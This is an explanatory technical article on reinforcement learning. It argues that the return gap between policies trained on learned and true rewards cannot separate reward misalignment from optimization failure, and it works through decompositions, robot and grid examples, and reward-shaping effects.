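# Separating reward misalignment from reinforcement learning failure when comparing trained policies

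## Learned rewards, true rewards and the usual comparison

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to act in ways that earn it reward. The reward is a number produced at each step by a reward function, which defines the task. For many games, a programmer can write this function in one line because the game already has a score. For jobs such as clearing a table or answering a question helpfully, nobody knows how to write it. Researchers therefore fit a reward function to human data, such as people's choices between two examples of behaviour, and train the agent on the fitted function.

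The usual way to check a learned reward function is to train one agent on it and another on the true reward function, where that is available, and then compare how well both agents perform by the true reward. If the first agent does much worse, the learned reward may be at fault, or the reinforcement learning algorithm may have failed. The comparison alone can't show which.

### States, policies and returns

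The standard model of a reinforcement learning task is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a rule (often random) for which state follows each action, a distribution of starting states, a reward function and a discount factor. The reward function R(s, a, s′) gives the reward for taking action a in state s and arriving in state s′. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

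A robot starts in a lobby. It can enter a near room or step into a corridor. From the corridor, it can enter a far room or stand still. Entering the near room earns a reward of 2, entering the far room earns 5, and every other step earns 0. The episode ends when the robot enters either room. The discount factor γ is 0.9.

A policy, written π, gives the probability of each action in each state. The return of an episode is the discounted sum of its rewards, in which the first reward counts in full, the second is multiplied by γ, the third by γ², and so on. A robot that enters the near room at once gets a return of 2. One that walks through the corridor to the far room gets 0 + 0.9 × 5 = 4.5, and one that tosses a fair coin to choose between these plans averages 3.25. G_R(π) is this average, the expected return of policy π under reward R. An optimal policy has the highest possible expected return,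 which here means walking straight to the far room. The regret of a policy is how far its expected return falls below that optimum, so a robot that always takes the near room has a regret of 4.5 − 2 = 2.5.

### Learning a reward from people

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, showed people pairs of video clips of an agent, each one to two seconds long, and asked which clip they preferred. To turn the choices into a reward function they used the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 that converts two scores into the probability that one side wins a comparison:

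P(clip 1 preferred to clip 2) = exp(R̂₁) / (exp(R̂₁) + exp(R̂₂))

Here R̂₁ and R̂₂ are the sums of the learned reward over the steps of each clip, and the hat marks an estimate. If the sums are equal, the probability that a person prefers the first clip is 0.5. If the first sum is larger by 1, the probability is about 0.73, and if it is larger by 3, about 0.95. Fitting means adjusting R̂, here a neural network, until these probabilities match people's choices as closely as possible. Only the difference between the two sums affects the probability, so the choices do not determine the reward's zero point.

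The other main source is demonstrations. *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (Michaud, Gleave and Russell, 2020) defines inverse reinforcement learning as inferring a reward function for which the demonstrator's behaviour is optimal. Many reward functions meet this condition. For example, if one room is worth 2, always walking to the far room is optimal whether the far room is worth 5 or 500. Methods therefore need an extra assumption to choose among the candidates. One common choice, described in the survey *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Wan and colleagues, 2025), is to assume that the demonstrator takes each path with a probability proportional to the exponential of its total reward.

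Chatbot developers use the preference route, which they call reinforcement learning from human feedback. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) divides it into collecting feedback, fitting a reward model (the field's usual name for a learned reward function) and optimizing the policy. A chatbot's faults can come from any of these stages.

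### The rollout method

A rollout is a run of a policy in its environment. In *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) called training a policy on a learned reward and then examining its rollouts the "rollout method", and traced it back to the earliest work on inverse reinforcement learning. The procedure below uses this method with a known true reward and a second policy as the standard of comparison.

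1. Learn R̂ from human data.
2. Train a policy on R̂ with some reinforcement learning algorithm. The result is π_R̂.
3. Train another policy on the true reward R, usually with the same algorithm and settings. The result is π_R.
4. Run both policies many times, score every run with R, and average.

The difference between the two averages, G_R(π_R) − G_R(π_R̂), is the return gap. The policy trained on the true reward, π_R, provides a baseline for the score of π_R̂, but some researchers leave out the third step and don't train it. Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions*, describe the common form as learning a reward, learning a policy on it, and evaluating that policy on the known reward.

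Christiano and colleagues ran the classic version of this comparison on Atari games and on eight simulated robotics tasks in MuJoCo, a physics simulator, where the software supplies a reward that they could hide from the agent. On the robotics tasks, they measured an agent trained from 700 human comparisons against one trained on the true reward, aiming to do nearly as well with far less information. On some tasks the agent trained from human feedback did better, and they suggested that the feedback might provide a reward that is easier to learn from. No policy can beat an optimal policy on true return, so, sampling noise aside, the policy used as the standard on those tasks was not optimal, even though it was trained on the true reward.

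The design remains in use for language models. *IR³* (2026) reconstructs the reward behind an already trained model. To check the reconstruction, it trains a new policy on that reward from the same starting point and reports the true-reward gap to the original policy. The gap was 0.06 to 0.26, which by the paper's calculation means the new policy achieves 96 to 99% of the original improvement. *EnGRICH* (2026), a paper on reward models that learn from written human critiques, freezes each reward model and holds the prompts, starting policy and optimization settings fixed across four training conditions, so that only the reward model differs. It uses evaluators independent of those reward models in place of R.

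The return gap is popular with good reason, since people train rewards to get behaviour and it measures behaviour on the scale that matters. It also ignores errors that have no consequences. Michaud and colleagues trained a reward function for a small grid in which an agent must reach a goal block. The function had apparently learned to output 1 whenever no goal block was visible, as happens when the agent stands on it, and 0 otherwise. This function looks wrong on inspection, and its outputs changed substantially in a second grid with two goals. Yet in both grids, policies trained on it earned almost the same true return as policies trained on the true reward. Conversely, *IR³* warns that a reconstructed reward may match the true one on average and still differ in the regions that most influence training.

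*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) credits 2009 work by Singh and colleagues with an older view of reward design, in which the best reward is whichever one leads a given learning procedure, in a given environment, to the behaviour that scores highest by the designer's own measure. Rollouts of the trained policy show whether a reward produces good behaviour with a particular algorithm and environment. But they show whether R̂ captures what people want only if we assume that training worked.

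The full comparison also needs R. Simulators and video games have it built in, and tasks with checkable answers can also provide it. Yu and colleagues note that in mathematics, a program can compare a model's answer with the correct one or pass a proof to a formal solver. Gleave and colleagues add that benchmark makers can train a proxy reward on a large human data set and use it in place of R when they test methods that learn from less data. In other settings R is usually unavailable, so researchers need other designs.

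### The objection

Gleave and colleagues wrote in 2020 that the rollout method cannot distinguish between a learned reward that fails to reflect what users prefer and a training process that fails to optimize the learned reward. They call the second case a false negative, because the reward is right but is judged to be wrong when the algorithm optimizes it poorly.

They also described false positives. Suppose an agent can reach places A, B and C, and the user likes A best and C least. A learned reward that ranks C above B still sends the agent to A, so the rollouts look perfect. If A later becomes unreachable, the agent goes to C, the worst choice. The reward function in Michaud and colleagues' grid has the same weakness, because an agent trained on that reward would be drawn to an object that removed all the goal blocks. Gleave and colleagues proposed comparing the learned and true reward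 functions directly, without using a policy, through a measure they named the EPIC distance.

Their argument concerns the policy trained on the learned reward, R̂. Comparing it with a policy trained on the true reward, R, adds a second training run, which can also fail.

Later papers repeated and extended this point. Michaud and colleagues observed that when rollouts miss the goal, the cause is often unclear and could be either the reward learning or the reinforcement learning. Wulfe and colleagues wrote that the usual approach "conflates deficiencies in the reward function with those of the policy search algorithm". They added that off-policy evaluation, which estimates a policy's return from recorded data rather than new runs, does not help, because it still evaluates the reward through a policy.

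Casper and colleagues applied the same objection to language models. The evaluation of a reward model may depend on the algorithm, network architecture, amount of compute and other settings, and they found it unclear which of these matter most. They had reason to expect this dependence, since deep reinforcement learning is unstable, sensitive to its random starting point and hard to reproduce. They also worried that human approval is often used both to train the reward model and to evaluate it, so errors in training and evaluation are correlated.

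Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, warn that a designer who keeps adjusting a reward until the trained policy behaves well may end up with a reward fitted to one algorithm. They propose evaluating rewards without training, using the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, which measures how closely a reward function's ranking of behaviours agrees with a person's, from −1 for exact reversal to 1 for full agreement.

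Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026) use that coefficient as their main measure in *Specifying Reward Functions for RL without Environment Sampling*. They learn rewards for simulated pandemic policy, insulin dosing and highway traffic. They know R in all three, so they could have run the usual comparison, but they instead checked how similarly R and R̂ rank 500 recorded trajectories. They say that training is expensive and that computing an optimal policy in these environments is infeasible. They do not name the confusion of causes as a reason, but their second reason leads to it, because without an optimal policy for R̂ one has to use a trained policy, whose faults may come from the algorithm. They also draw the same distinction when they say they want aligned rewards rather than rewards that can train policies.

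Other recent work shows how much the choice of learner can matter. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* compares methods in which a language model writes a reward function as code and revises it after training. For two of the four task groups, the researchers deliberately chose a modest learning setup because, they explain, a stronger one solves several of the tasks under almost any reasonable reward and so hides the differences between rewards. *Why2Speak* (2026) reports a case in which chance variation between training runs exceeded the measured differences between reward objectives.

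### Misalignment and optimization failure

Reward misalignment means that the learned reward ranks policies differently from the true reward. In a driving example from Muslimani and colleagues, this happens even though the learned reward orders the individual outcomes correctly. The true reward gives a safe trip a return of 10, staying parked 0, and a crash −50. A driver who crashes on one trip in ten averages 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4, which is better than staying parked. If a learned reward gives the crash −100 and keeps the other two values, the same driver averages −1, which is worse than staying parked.

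How much the misalignment matters depends on which policies are available. If the car can learn to drive without crashing, safe driving is optimal under both rewards, so the misalignment causes no regret. If the best it can do is crash one time in ten, the optimal policy for the learned reward R̂ is to stay parked, which has a regret of 4 under the true reward R. Misalignment is serious when the optimal policy for R̂ has high regret under R.

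Optimization failure means that the algorithm did not find an optimal policy for the reward it was given. It can occur with R̂ or with R, so it doesn't show whether the reward was right. Suppose the lobby robot trains on a learned reward of 10 for the far room and 4 for the near one. These are double the true rewards, so the learned reward ranks every policy correctly. If the algorithm finds the near room early and stops exploring, the robot still goes to the near room. A misaligned reward can lead to the same behavior even when training succeeds. If the learned reward is 3 for either room, the optimal policy is to go to the near one, because 3 now beats 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 later.

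The table gives the notation, with values for this last reward. An asterisk marks an optimal policy, and policies without one are those the algorithm produced.

| Term | Symbol | In the lobby, with R̂ = 3 for either room |
|---|---|---|
| True reward | R | 5 for the far room, 2 for the near room |
| Learned reward | R̂ | 3 for either room |
| True return of a policy | G_R(π) | 4.5 for the far room, 2 for the near room |
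| Learned return of a policy | G_R̂(π) | 2.7 for the far room, 3 for the near room |
| Optimal policies | π\*_R and π\*_R̂ | far room and near room |
| Trained policies | π_R and π_R̂ | depends on the training runs |
| Regret of a policy | G_R(π\*_R) − G_R(π) | 2.5 for the near room |
| Return gap | G_R(π_R) − G_R(π_R̂) | 2.5 if both training runs succeed |

Regret compares a policy with the best possible one, so it is never negative, whereas the return gap compares two trained policies and can be positive or negative.

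## Why the return gap does not identify the cause

The return gap compares two trained policies, and either may fall short of the best policy for its own reward. The policy trained on R̂ can also lose true return because R̂ rewards the wrong thing. An experiment that reports only the gap combines all three losses into one number.

### The decomposition

The gap is G_R(π_R) − G_R(π_R̂). To split it, we bring in two policies that the experiment may never produce: the optimal policy for the true reward, π\*_R, and the optimal policy for the learned reward, π\*_R̂. They give three differences, all in units of true return:

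- M = G_R(π\*_R) − G_R(π\*_R̂), the true return lost by optimizing R̂ perfectly (M for misalignment)
- L = G_R(π\*_R̂) − G_R(π_R̂), the shortfall of training on the learned reward
- T = G_R(π\*_R) − G_R(π_R), the shortfall of training on the true reward

When we add M and L, the term G_R(π\*_R̂) cancels. What remains is G_R(π\*_R) − G_R(π_R̂), the regret of the policy trained on R̂. T is the regret of the policy trained on R. Subtracting it cancels G_R(π\*_R) and leaves the gap:

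return gap = M + L − T

This is an identity, so it holds for any environment, algorithm or pair of rewards. M and T are never negative, because no policy earns more true return than π\*_R. L can have either sign, because π\*_R̂ is the best policy by learned return but L is measured in true return. If R̂ rewards something harmful, an algorithm that optimizes R̂ badly may do less harm than one that optimizes it well. M + L is a regret and can't be negative, so L is never below −M, and if M is 0, poor training on R̂ can't increase true return.

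Negative values of L are a practical concern. *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (McKinney, Krueger and colleagues, 2023) describes earlier experiments by Pan and others on hand-written rewards with deliberate flaws. Making the agent more capable sometimes raised its score on the flawed reward and lowered its true return. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) reports something similar for language models, using a strong separate reward model as a stand-in for R. Three learned rewards did about equally well at picking the best of n responses from a fixed model. But when the researchers trained a policy on each reward with PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, two of the three policies soon got worse by the stand-in for R. Nobody knows the optimal policy for those rewards, so the experiment can't give a value for L, but we would expect true return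 to fall during training where L is negative.

Theorists of reinforcement learning from human feedback use related quantities. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical treatment, argues that a learned reward's average error matters less than the true utility lost by choosing the response that the learned reward scores highest. For a single prompt, that loss is M. *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF* (2026) splits a policy's suboptimality into three errors, one of which is optimization error.

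### Three behaviours and five experiments

Suppose a kitchen robot can learn one of three behaviours. In behaviour A it clears the table and stacks the dishes, for a true return of 10. In B it carries off only the cups, for a true return of 4. In C it sweeps everything into the bin, for a true return of 0. The table shows five experiments with this robot. The second column gives the behaviour with the highest learned return, and the next two give the behaviours that training produced.

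| What happened | Optimal for R̂ | Trained on R̂ | Trained on R | M | L | T | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R̂ favours B, both runs succeed | B | B | A | 6 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| R̂ favours A, training on R̂ fails | A | B | A | 0 | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| R̂ favours C, training on R̂ fails | C | B | A | 10 | −4 | 0 | 6 |
| R̂ favours C, both runs fail | C | B | B | 10 | −4 | 6 | 0 |
| R̂ favours A, training on R fails | A | A | B | 0 | 0 | 6 | −6 |

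When **(M, L, T) = (6, 0, 0)**, the whole gap of 6 comes from the reward. People compared video clips in which the robot often dropped plates, and the reward fitted to their comparisons penalizes touching plates at all. Carrying off only the cups is optimal for this reward, and the algorithm finds that policy.

In the **(0, 6, 0)** case, the learned reward ranks the three behaviours correctly, but stacking dishes takes a long sequence of precise movements, and the algorithm settles on the cups before it discovers the rest. The gap is again 6, but the learned reward did not cause it.

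**(10, −4, 0).** The clips showed only the tabletop, and people preferred those in which more dishes left it per second. The learned reward R̂ therefore depends on how fast the dishes leave the table, not on where they end up. Sweeping everything into the bin is fastest, so C alone is optimal under R̂. The algorithm never finds the sweeping movement and settles on carrying off the cups, which is faster than stacking dishes. Optimizing R̂ perfectly would lower the true return by 10, but the policy from the failed training loses 4 less, so the gap is 6.

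**(10, −4, 6).** The learned reward is the same, but the algorithm now fails on the true reward too, stopping at the cups as before, so the return gap is 0. A researcher would report that the learned reward works as well as the true one, even though the learned reward's optimal policy throws the dishes away.

In the case **(0, 0, 6)**, the learned reward ranks the behaviours correctly. It also gives credit for each dish moved, so it is easier to learn from than the true reward, which is given only at the end. The robot learns A from R̂ but only B from R. The gap is −6, which makes the learned reward look better than the true one.

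A gap of 6 does not narrow the possible values of M. Only A and B differ by 6, so in this kitchen we can infer from the gap that the policy trained on R reached A and the policy trained on R̂ reached B. But M depends on which behaviour is optimal for R̂. M is 0 if that behaviour is A, 6 if it is B and 10 if it is C, and the table includes a gap of 6 in each case.

The three cases call for different remedies. Suppose the researcher sees the gap of 6 and switches to an algorithm that always finds the optimal policy under R̂. The gap closes if R̂ favours A, stays at 6 if it favours B, and grows to 10 if it favours C. Collecting more human comparisons could help if R̂ favours B or C, but would waste money if it favours A, because M is already 0.

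The gap does put lower bounds on the two regrets. Since M + L = gap + T, and T is at least 0, the regret of the policy trained on R̂ is at least the gap. Since M + L is also at least 0, a negative gap means that T is at least the gap's absolute value. Gleave and colleagues report such a case in PointMaze, a simulated task where an agent steers around a wall to a goal. They learned a reward from preference comparisons in one maze, then trained new policies in a second maze with the wall moved. Averaged over nine runs, policies trained on the learned reward had a true return of −5.04, and policies trained on the true reward had −6.59. The gap is −1.55, so apart from sampling error T was at least 1.55, but M could have been zero or large.

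### The same ambiguity in a small grid

Jueng (2026), in *Q-Learning Lab*, ran into this problem while building a teaching tool. An agent on a five-by-five grid starts in one corner and receives a reward of +10 for reaching the opposite corner, −10 for falling into either of two pits, and −0.1 for any other step. Jueng changed the pit reward and retrained the agent. The agent ended in a pit in all ten runs with a pit reward of +5, and in all ten with +20.

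We can treat the original reward as R and the edited one as R̂. With Jueng's discount factor of 0.95, the best route to the goal has a true return of 6.38, and a four-step walk into the nearest pit has a true return of about −8.86. Agents trained on the original reward learned to reach the goal, so T is 0. The gap for an agent that takes the four-step walk into the pit is about 15.2 under either edit.

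The 15.2 gap has opposite causes in the two cases. With a pit reward of +5, the pit is worth about 4.0 under the edited reward and the goal is still worth 6.38, so the optimal policy goes to the goal, M is 0, and the whole 15.2 is L. The agent rarely gets far enough to learn what the goal is worth because the pits are closer to the start and end the episode. With +20, the pit is worth 16.86 and walking into it is optimal, so M is 15.2 and L is 0. The optimal policy switches from the goal to the pit at a pit reward of about 7.77. Jueng could tell the two cases apart because the grid is small enough to solve exactly, and admits first misreading the +5 case as reward hacking, in which an agent exploits a flawed reward.

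### When several policies are optimal for the learned reward

The definitions of M and L refer to "the" optimal policy for R̂, but there may be more than one. Ties among optimal policies for R don't matter because these policies all have the same true return, but policies that tie on R̂ can have very different true returns.

Suppose the kitchen robot's learned reward is instead given only for an empty table. A and C then tie for the highest score, and training produces B. If we take A as the optimal policy, M is 0 and L is 6. If we take C, M is 10 and L is −4. The sum is 6 in both cases, so the decomposition still holds, but how much of the gap we attribute to the reward and how much to training depends on which tied policy we choose by convention.

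The same difficulty arises in bilevel optimization, where one party sets the terms and a second party then optimizes under them. A designer who writes a reward for a learning agent is the first party, and *Incentive Design for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) treats reward design this way without assuming a unique optimal policy. *A Sensitivity-Based Method for Bilevel Optimization Problems* (2025) points out that the designer's problem is not well posed when the second party has several optimal choices. It gives the two standard repairs, which are to assume that the second party makes the optimal choice that is best for the designer (the optimistic version) or worst for the designer (the pessimistic version). *A Review of Bilevel Optimization* (2025) notes that the pessimistic version is harder to compute, because finding the worst of the optimal choices adds a third layer to the problem.

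Another convention, used in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026), is to number the possible outcome distributions in advance and break ties by taking the lowest number. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues describe averaging the true return over all optimal policies for the learned reward, though they don't use this measure. In the kitchen example, the true returns of A and C average 5, so M is 5. But averaging requires a rule for counting policies, because a robot that chooses between A and C at random, with any probabilities, is also optimal for R̂.

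The worst case is usually the right choice for judging a learned reward. If training on the tied reward produces C, the algorithm has fully optimized R̂, so the loss of 10 should count toward M. The pessimistic convention counts it there, while the optimistic one records it as a training shortfall. When all the optimal policies are known, it is better still to report M as a range, here 0 to 10, because the width shows how much true return can vary among policies that are optimal under R̂.

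### Why more random seeds do not help

Training involves chance, such as in the neural network's initial settings and the actions the agent tries. A random seed fixes these chance events, and researchers repeat training with different seeds to average out their effects. M doesn't depend on the seed, so the average gap over many runs tends towards M + (average L) − (average T).

Suppose the gap from one pair of runs has a standard deviation of 3. With 9 pairs, the standard error of the average is 3/√9 = 1. With 900 pairs it is 0.1, and a researcher can report a gap of 6.0 ± 0.2. This is precise enough to rule out a gap of 5 or 7, but it doesn't rule out any of the three explanations, because each of them predicts a gap of exactly 6.

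Econometricians call this an identification problem. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, separates it from statistical imprecision and describes it as the difficulty that persists however large the sample grows. *Identification and Statistical Decision Theory* (2022) adds that more data of the same kind can't solve it. In Jueng's grid, for example, all ten seeds agreed under both edits, so there was almost no statistical uncertainty, but the causes were still opposite.

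Measuring the gap still requires multiple seeds. *How Many Random Seeds?* (Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer, 2018) explains how the number of seeds affects the chance of finding a false difference between two algorithms or missing a real one. *Position* (2024), a critique of benchmarking in reinforcement learning, found that confidence intervals were unreliable with fewer than about 100 seeds for each algorithm and environment. Few studies of learned rewards use close to that many, so the size of many published gaps is uncertain, as well as their cause.

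### False negatives and false positives

The experiment with (M, L, T) = (0, 6, 0) is what Gleave and colleagues call a false negative, a good reward that the algorithm fails to optimize.

Their false positive, in which the learned reward ranks the behaviours A, C, B instead of A, B, C, involves no training failure. While the robot can stack dishes and both runs succeed, M, L, T and the gap are all 0. If someone locks the cupboard, A becomes impossible. Of the remaining behaviours, the true reward ranks B highest, and the learned reward ranks C highest. B has a return of 4 and C has a return of 0, so M is now 4, and robots trained successfully with the cupboard locked would show a gap of 4.

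The gap is also 0 in the kitchen where both runs fail, but there M is 10 from the start and does not show in the gap because of two training failures. In Gleave and colleagues' example, M really is 0 in the kitchen where the test took place, so even a perfect measurement of M there would miss the fault. *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) uses a stricter notion of regret that would detect it. For every pair of policies, optimal or not, this regret measures how much true return is lost in moving from one to another that the learned reward scores at least as highly. Moving from B to C loses 4, whether or not A is available.

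A change in the environment can expose a fault in a reward even if every state is still reachable. Gleave and colleagues built two rewards for a three-by-three grid, named Path and Cliff, that have the same optimal policy when the agent always moves where it intends. If the grid is slippery, the optimal policy for Cliff takes a detour along the top row, with a penalty of 1, to avoid the risk of sliding into a cell with a penalty of 4. The two rewards would appear equivalent in rollouts from the grid without slipping.

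Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) report a near miss of this kind in robotics in *CriticHack*. They trained simulated robots to open the middle drawer of a cabinet. Some runs used Robometer, a learned reward that scores camera images, and others used the true signal, which was the simulator's own record of whether the robot had completed the task. All runs had the same starting policy, optimizer and training budget. Success rose by 10.2 percentage points with Robometer and by 13.9 with the true signal, so the return gap, measured in success rate, was 3.7 points (95% interval about 0 to 7.6). But training on Robometer produced 9.2 points more failures in which the robot opened the wrong drawer. On a physical robot arm, the return gap was 2.5 points, well within the noise, but the robot opened the wrong drawer in 24.2% of trials after training on Robometer, compared with 10.0% after training on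 the true signal.

The true signal scores opening the wrong drawer and opening no drawer as equal failures, so the gap doesn't show the difference between them. Robometer scored wrong-drawer runs almost as highly as successes. In a second task, stacking a cube, training on Robometer raised the rate of stacking the wrong cube from 20% to 69% in one arrangement of the objects but did not raise it in the other two. M could also be large in the drawer task. Even after training on the true signal, the simulated robots succeeded only about 31% of the time. If a much better policy exists, T is large, and M + L is 3.7 points larger than T.

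### What would identify M

Rearranging the decomposition gives M = gap − L + T, so a researcher has to know something about L and T to find M from the gap.

The cleanest way to isolate M is to make the other two terms zero by using a method that is certain to find an optimal policy for each reward. The gap then equals M, apart from any difference caused by the choice among tied policies. Exact solution does this for small problems such as Jueng's grid, but it is infeasible for the simulators that Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues used.

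The next best thing is to bound them. If the gap is 6, L lies between −1 and 1, and T is at most 1, then M lies between 5 and 8. T may be easy to bound, for instance in a game with a known maximum score. L is harder to bound because it depends on the true return of a policy that is optimal for R̂, which is hard to infer from good training scores on R̂. Suppose the learned returns of A, B and C are 10, 2 and 9.9, and training produces C. C's learned return is within 1% of the best possible, but L is 10. Turning a small shortfall on R̂ into a bound on L also requires knowing how much true return varies among policies with nearly optimal learned return.

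Using the same algorithm for both rewards doesn't bound either quantity, and it doesn't make L and T equal, because some rewards are harder to optimize than others.

The remaining option is to compare R and R̂ directly, without training a policy on either, which removes L and T from the comparison. This usually gives only an upper bound on M. For example, Skalse and colleagues prove that their distance between two reward functions bounds the worst-case regret, but M can be small even when the bound is large.

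## Why using the same algorithm for both rewards does not cancel its errors

A researcher might reply that careful experiments already deal with this problem by training both policies with the same algorithm, training budget and starting policy. Any weakness of the algorithm then affects both policies and should cancel when we subtract one score from the other. In the notation above, L would equal T and the return gap would equal M.

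Using the same algorithm for both rewards does not cancel its errors, because the algorithm's shortfall depends on the reward it optimizes. A kitchen scale that always reads 50 grams too high still gives the correct difference between two weights, but only because its error is the same each time. We can count on L and T being equal on average only if R̂ is R multiplied by a positive constant and the algorithm ignores scale. In that case M is 0, so there is nothing to detect. Sharing the algorithm is still worthwhile, because it prevents a difference in budget or code from being mistaken for a difference between the rewards.

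### Same optimal policies, different learning speeds

Two rewards can have exactly the same optimal policies and still differ greatly in difficulty. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, showed how to construct such pairs. They choose a potential Φ, which can be any function that gives each state a number, and add this term to the reward for a step from state s to state s′:

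F(s, a, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

This addition, known as potential shaping, changes the return of every policy by the same amount. The first step of an episode adds γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀). The next step adds γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁) after discounting, so the two γΦ(s₁) terms cancel. Later terms cancel in the same way, and if the potential is 0 wherever an episode ends, only −Φ(s₀) remains. This depends on the starting state but not on the policy, so the ranking of policies stays the same and M is 0.

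Other kinds of bonus lack this guarantee. In *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, lecture slides on the paper, Klassen (2016) cites a 1998 experiment by Randløv and Alstrøm. They rewarded an agent on a simulated bicycle for driving towards a goal but did not penalize it for driving away, and the agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres. If the bonus had been based on a potential, without discounting, the total bonus for a full circle would have been 0.

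The lobby robot shows how shaping affects difficulty. Suppose a helpful potential is 4.5 in the lobby and 5 in the corridor, which are the best returns available from those places. An unhelpful potential is 0 in the lobby and −10 in the corridor. Both are 0 in the two rooms, where episodes end. With γ = 0.9, the rewards become:

| Step or plan | True reward R | R with helpful shaping | R with unhelpful shaping |
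|---|---|---|---|
| Lobby to near room | 2 | −2.5 | 2 |
| Lobby to corridor | 0 | 0 | −9 |
| Corridor to far room | 5 | 0 | 15 |
| Standing still in the corridor | 0 | −0.5 | 1 |
| Return of going to the near room | 2 | −2.5 | 2 |
| Return of going to the far room | 4.5 | 0 | 4.5 |

The far room beats the near room by 2.5 in every column. Suppose the robot learns by Q-learning, a standard algorithm that keeps an estimate of the return from each action in each state. After every step, it moves the estimate for the action taken towards a target, which is the reward just received plus γ times the highest estimate in the next state. All estimates start at 0, and each update moves the estimate a tenth of the way to its target. The robot takes the action with the highest estimate, except on 5% of its steps, when it acts at random.

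With helpful shaping, one visit to the near room lowers its estimate to −0.25 while the corridor's stays at 0, so the robot prefers the corridor from then on. With the true reward, the near room's estimate soon climbs to about 2, and the robot enters the corridor only by chance, in about one episode in forty. If it always continues to the far room, it needs 15 visits to the corridor, or about 600 episodes, before the corridor's estimate passes 2. With unhelpful shaping, the first visit lowers the corridor's estimate to −0.9, and the robot needs 28 visits, or about 1,100 episodes.

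The return gap then depends on the budget:

- With 400 episodes, a typical run on R ends at the near room. If R̂ is the helpful version, T is 2.5, L is 0 and the gap is −2.5.
- With 800 episodes, a typical run on R succeeds. If R̂ is the unhelpful version, L is 2.5, T is 0 and the gap is 2.5.
- With 2,000 episodes, training succeeds on all three rewards and the gap is 0.

M is 0 in every case, and both arms always use the same algorithm, budget and starting estimates.

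Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, found that Q-learning can succeed with one shaped reward and fail with another that has the same optimal policy. They added a constant to the potential of every non-terminal state. This doesn't change the potential's ranking of those states, but it raises or lowers the reward for every step before the last. On its first visit to a state, Q-learning raises an action's estimated value only if the reward exceeds (1 − γ) times the initial estimate, so the constant can determine whether the agent repeats good moves or avoids them. In a grid with a reward only at the goal, they tried initial estimates of −1, 0 and 1. For each, only the matching constant led to the optimal policy within 250,000 steps, and with the other constants the agent didn't improve at all.

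They also tested DQN, which replaces the table of estimates with a neural network, on Cart Pole, a simulated cart that must keep a pole upright. DQN learns this task well without shaping. With a shift of zero or below, it learned faster and reached a better policy, but with a shift above zero, its performance stayed close to zero. A positive shift adds a large reward to the step that ends the episode, and a Cart Pole episode ends when the pole tips too far. If R is the unshaped reward and R̂ is the reward with a positive shift, the return gap is almost as large as the baseline policy's entire score, even though M is 0.

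A learned reward can contain unintended shaping. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) extends the 1999 theorem to the full set of transformations that preserve optimal policies, and connects them to the ambiguity of reward learning. For instance, demonstrations of optimal behaviour fit R and R + F equally well, so the data can't determine which one the fitting procedure returns, and one may be much harder to learn from than the other.

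### Learned rewards that beat the true reward

Christiano and colleagues saw this effect with rewards learned from human comparisons and also from synthetic ones, in which a program always preferred the clip with the higher true reward. Averaged over five runs, agents trained with 1,400 synthetic comparisons did slightly better on the simulated robotics tasks than agents trained on the true reward. The program based its choices only on R, so R̂ can't have captured the goal better than R did. The researchers suggested that R̂ was slightly better shaped, because their fitting procedure gives positive rewards to behaviour that usually leads to high reward later.

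The effect of human comparisons was clearest in Enduro, an Atari driving game. An agent that explores at random rarely passes other cars, so A3C, the algorithm cited for comparison, has trouble learning from the game's own score. People tended to reward any progress towards passing, and the agent trained on their comparisons outperformed A3C. The human result comes from a single run, but it was comparable to results achieved with DQN. DQN's results suggest that the game's score was learnable and that much of A3C's shortfall came from using that score with that particular algorithm.

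Human comparisons also beat synthetic ones on Ant, a simulated walking robot, apparently because the instructions asked people to prefer clips in which the robot stood upright. The paper doesn't report that human comparisons beat the true reward there.

The two arms also differed in their training setup, although they used the same algorithm. The researchers used settings that had worked well on traditional reinforcement learning tasks, where agents train on the true reward. For the robotics tasks, they adjusted the setting that controls exploration because the learned reward kept changing during training. They also rescaled the learned reward to a mean of zero and a constant spread. These choices are reasonable, but each can affect L and T differently.

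### Reward variance and the speed of training

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) proved a related result for language models in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*. The model is the policy, and each action is a complete answer to a prompt. Policy gradient methods, such as PPO, make answers with above-average rewards more likely and those with below-average rewards less likely. If nearly all the answers the model is likely to give have similar rewards, these methods have little basis for making some of them more likely than others.

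Reward variance measures this spread. For one prompt, it is the variance of the reward over answers drawn from the current policy. This equals half the average squared difference between the rewards of two random answers. Suppose a model gives a good answer half the time and a bad one half the time. If the good answer earns 1 and the bad one earns −1, the variance is 1. Rewards of 0.01 and −0.01 rank the answers identically, but their variance is 0.0001.

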